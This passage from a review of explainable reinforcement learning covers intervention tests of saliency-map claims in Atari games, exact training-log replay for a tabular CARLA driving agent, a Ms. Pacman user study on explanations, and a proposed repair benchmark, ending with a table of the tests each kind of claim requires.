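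Even a good result applies only to the kind of feature the tester planted. A hint pixel, for example, is small, stays in one place and determines the action by itself. A method that finds it may still fail on an agent that compares the ball's path with its paddle's position.

### Changing the game to test a claim

Positive controls test an explanation method on agents built for the purpose. To check whether an explanation of any other agent is right, researchers have to intervene on that agent or its environment by changing the factor named in the explanation, then see whether the predicted effect follows.

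Researchers have seldom done this. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 of the papers they surveyed. All 46 treated a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Three claims had further evidence, but only two of these involved changing the input. The third relied on more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims could not be tested at all, such as one that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

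Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then change the state of the game and let the game draw the new frame, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which every object can be edited. They prefer changes that leave the relevant concept intact. For instance, mirroring the bricks in Breakout moves a tunnel but doesn't remove it. Moving the player to a new position is riskier, because it can alter several relevant things at once.

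They tested three claims, using three types of saliency map.

**Testing whether a Breakout agent aims at tunnels.** The map of a Breakout agent highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the gap. Instead, the highlight weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. Because the highlight depended on where the tunnel was, it wasn't evidence of a general ability to aim at tunnels.

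**An Amidar agent uses the score as a guide.** In Amidar, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies, and the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. Every change affected the agent's rewards, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

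Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent watches nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency that was very unlikely to be chance. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five enemies showed a significant effect.

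None of the three claims held up in the form the maps had suggested. The Amidar result is more mixed than the others, because the fall in reward is good evidence that the agent depended on the score in some way. But how brightly the map highlighted the score did not indicate how the agent used it.

The Breakout test measured the saliency of the moved tunnel, but the claim was about where the agent sends the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides of the screen and rely on different pixels each time. Counting how often the ball enters the moved tunnel would test the claim directly, without a saliency map. Beylier and colleagues likewise say that their attention profiles cannot establish on their own that a policy uses a feature, so they combine the profiles with tests of behaviour, such as changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout.

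The same approach could test a claim from the original Pong study. As the ball approached, the agent's map highlighted little except its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions. Sticky actions or moving the ball slightly in mid-flight would disrupt such a series. If the agent still returned the ball after both changes, the inference would be wrong.

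### Replaying an agent's training

Some explanations refer to the agent's past. For example, a driving agent might brake at a junction because it once left the road there. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tests explanations of this kind exactly. This is possible because its agent uses a table instead of a neural network. The table stores a separate Q-value for each combination of state and action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value.

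The researchers logged every update to the table while the agent learned to drive a 232-metre loop in CARLA, a driving simulator. They call an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained agent exactly, so they can compute the agent that would result if some updates were omitted, or if those updates were kept without their penalties.

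On the full driving task, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When the researchers omitted all the bad experiences from the last part of training, it reached the goal from none, and the result was the same when they omitted only the penalties. The omission removed about 22% of the updates, and the researchers did not test removing an equal number of ordinary updates. Part of the drop may therefore come from having fewer updates.

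The more informative test concerns single decisions. The researchers found 47 where the trained agent chose one action and an altered agent that was about to fail chose another. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the trained agent's choice when removed or neutralised. They predicted that the trained agent would switch to the altered agent's action, not just to any of the remaining eight.

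| Change to the training log | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove or neutralise the bad experiences named in the explanation | 47 of 47, of which 46 switched to the predicted action |
| Remove the same number of other bad experiences at random | 0 of 47 |
| Remove ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same state | 6 of 26 |

In 25 of the 47 cases, one bad experience was enough to change the agent's choice. In one example, the agent steered left and braked where the failing agent drove straight on with the throttle open. It preferred its choice to driving straight on by 6.14 points. Removing the penalty for one earlier drive off the road reduced this margin to 0.48. Removing the whole experience reduced it to −1.49, so the agent would have driven straight on. The penalty thus accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63-point change, or about 74%.

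The researchers searched for groups that would change the decision, so the number of changes in the first row of the table is not very surprising. The more important result is that 46 of the 47 changes went to the predicted action. The random removals are an easy comparison because they came from elsewhere in the agent's table, where an update has little effect on distant states. Removing ordinary experiences from the same state is a harder test. This changed the decision in almost a quarter of the cases, so the bad experiences are not always the only cause.

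In nine runs where the altered agent was about to fail, the researchers also handed control to the trained agent at the decision in question. The trained agent reached the goal in three of these runs, while the altered agent, which lacked the bad experiences named in the explanation, failed in all nine. In the other six runs, the decision came only one to four steps before the car left the road, too late for either agent to recover.

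These results come from an agent trained once at each stage. Many of its choices on the full task were near ties, which a small change could reverse. Replaying a fixed log also ignores that an agent with different experiences would then have explored different states. The main limitation is the use of a table. In a neural network, one update alters weights that affect many states, so Irfan and colleagues expect that the effect of removing an experience would have to be estimated. Their exact results could serve as known answers for testing such estimates.

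### Do explanations help people?

An explanation can be accurate and still be useless to its reader. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could work out an agent's goal. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

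One hundred participants each answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Every question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose one of the four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding |
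|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video led to better-than-chance accuracy for every goal. The reward summary's success came mostly from the agent whose goal was to die, the only agent with negative expected rewards. Participants identified that goal 50.5% of the time and averaged about 30% on the other three.

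Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, though it led to barely half as many correct answers. When they were very confident about an answer based on that description, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

SARFA had the lowest accuracy here, although it ranked highest of the methods in the insertion-metric table for explaining the choice of action. These results are compatible because a map can correctly show which pixels affect the next move without revealing the agent's goal. For every goal, the participants' most common answer was wrong.

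The study has no condition without an explanation. The winning method shows the agent playing, and people may be able to infer a goal from any video of its play. Towers and colleagues also note that some participants found the instructions confusing, that each method was tested with only four questions, and that the agents sometimes performed poorly at their own goals.

EvalXRL, the repair benchmark that Rachum and colleagues have proposed, includes the missing comparison. They plan to give an AI coding agent a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent and one explanation method, and to measure how well the broken agent performs after repair. The score is

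(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where each P is the performance of one version of the agent, and the clean version never had the fault. In one planned fault, the agent collects treasures in a small grid but discounts future rewards by 0.3 per step instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is two steps further away than a treasure worth 1 then counts as only 0.9 against 1, so the agent settles for the smaller one.

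Every method has to beat a baseline in which the coding agent works without any explanation. If the agent scores 0.8 with a saliency method and 0.6 without one, the method is credited with 0.2. Giving the agent a plain description of the fault shows roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault by drawing the agent's attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

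EvalXRL has no results yet, so it provides no evidence for or against any method. EvalXRL also acknowledges that a coding agent may recognise common faults from its training, and that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

### Which tests a claim needs

The table lists the minimum tests for each claim someone might make about an explanation. Passing the tests for one claim doesn't support the others, and some claims about an agent need no explanation method.

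| Claim | Least set of tests |
|---|---|
| The method's output depends on what the network learned | Weight-randomisation test, with repeated runs on the trained network to measure noise |
| The method's output reflects what agents learn from their observations | The tests above, plus control agents with uninformative observations and a comparison between real agents |
| The method identifies features that agents use | The tests above, plus positive controls that use a feature and others that see it but ignore it, both confirmed by behaviour |
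| This agent uses this feature | A change to the feature alone in the game state, with the effect on the agent's actions measured |
| This explanation of this decision is right | A change to what the explanation names, with the resulting action predicted in advance, plus equally large changes to things it doesn't name |
| This is the only explanation that fits | Interventions for which the rival explanations predict different actions |
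| The agent will behave the same way in a new setting | Tests of its behaviour in that setting |
| The explanation helps people understand the agent | Questions with known answers, put to people with and without the explanation |
| The explanation helps someone repair the agent | Repairs of known faults, with and without the explanation |
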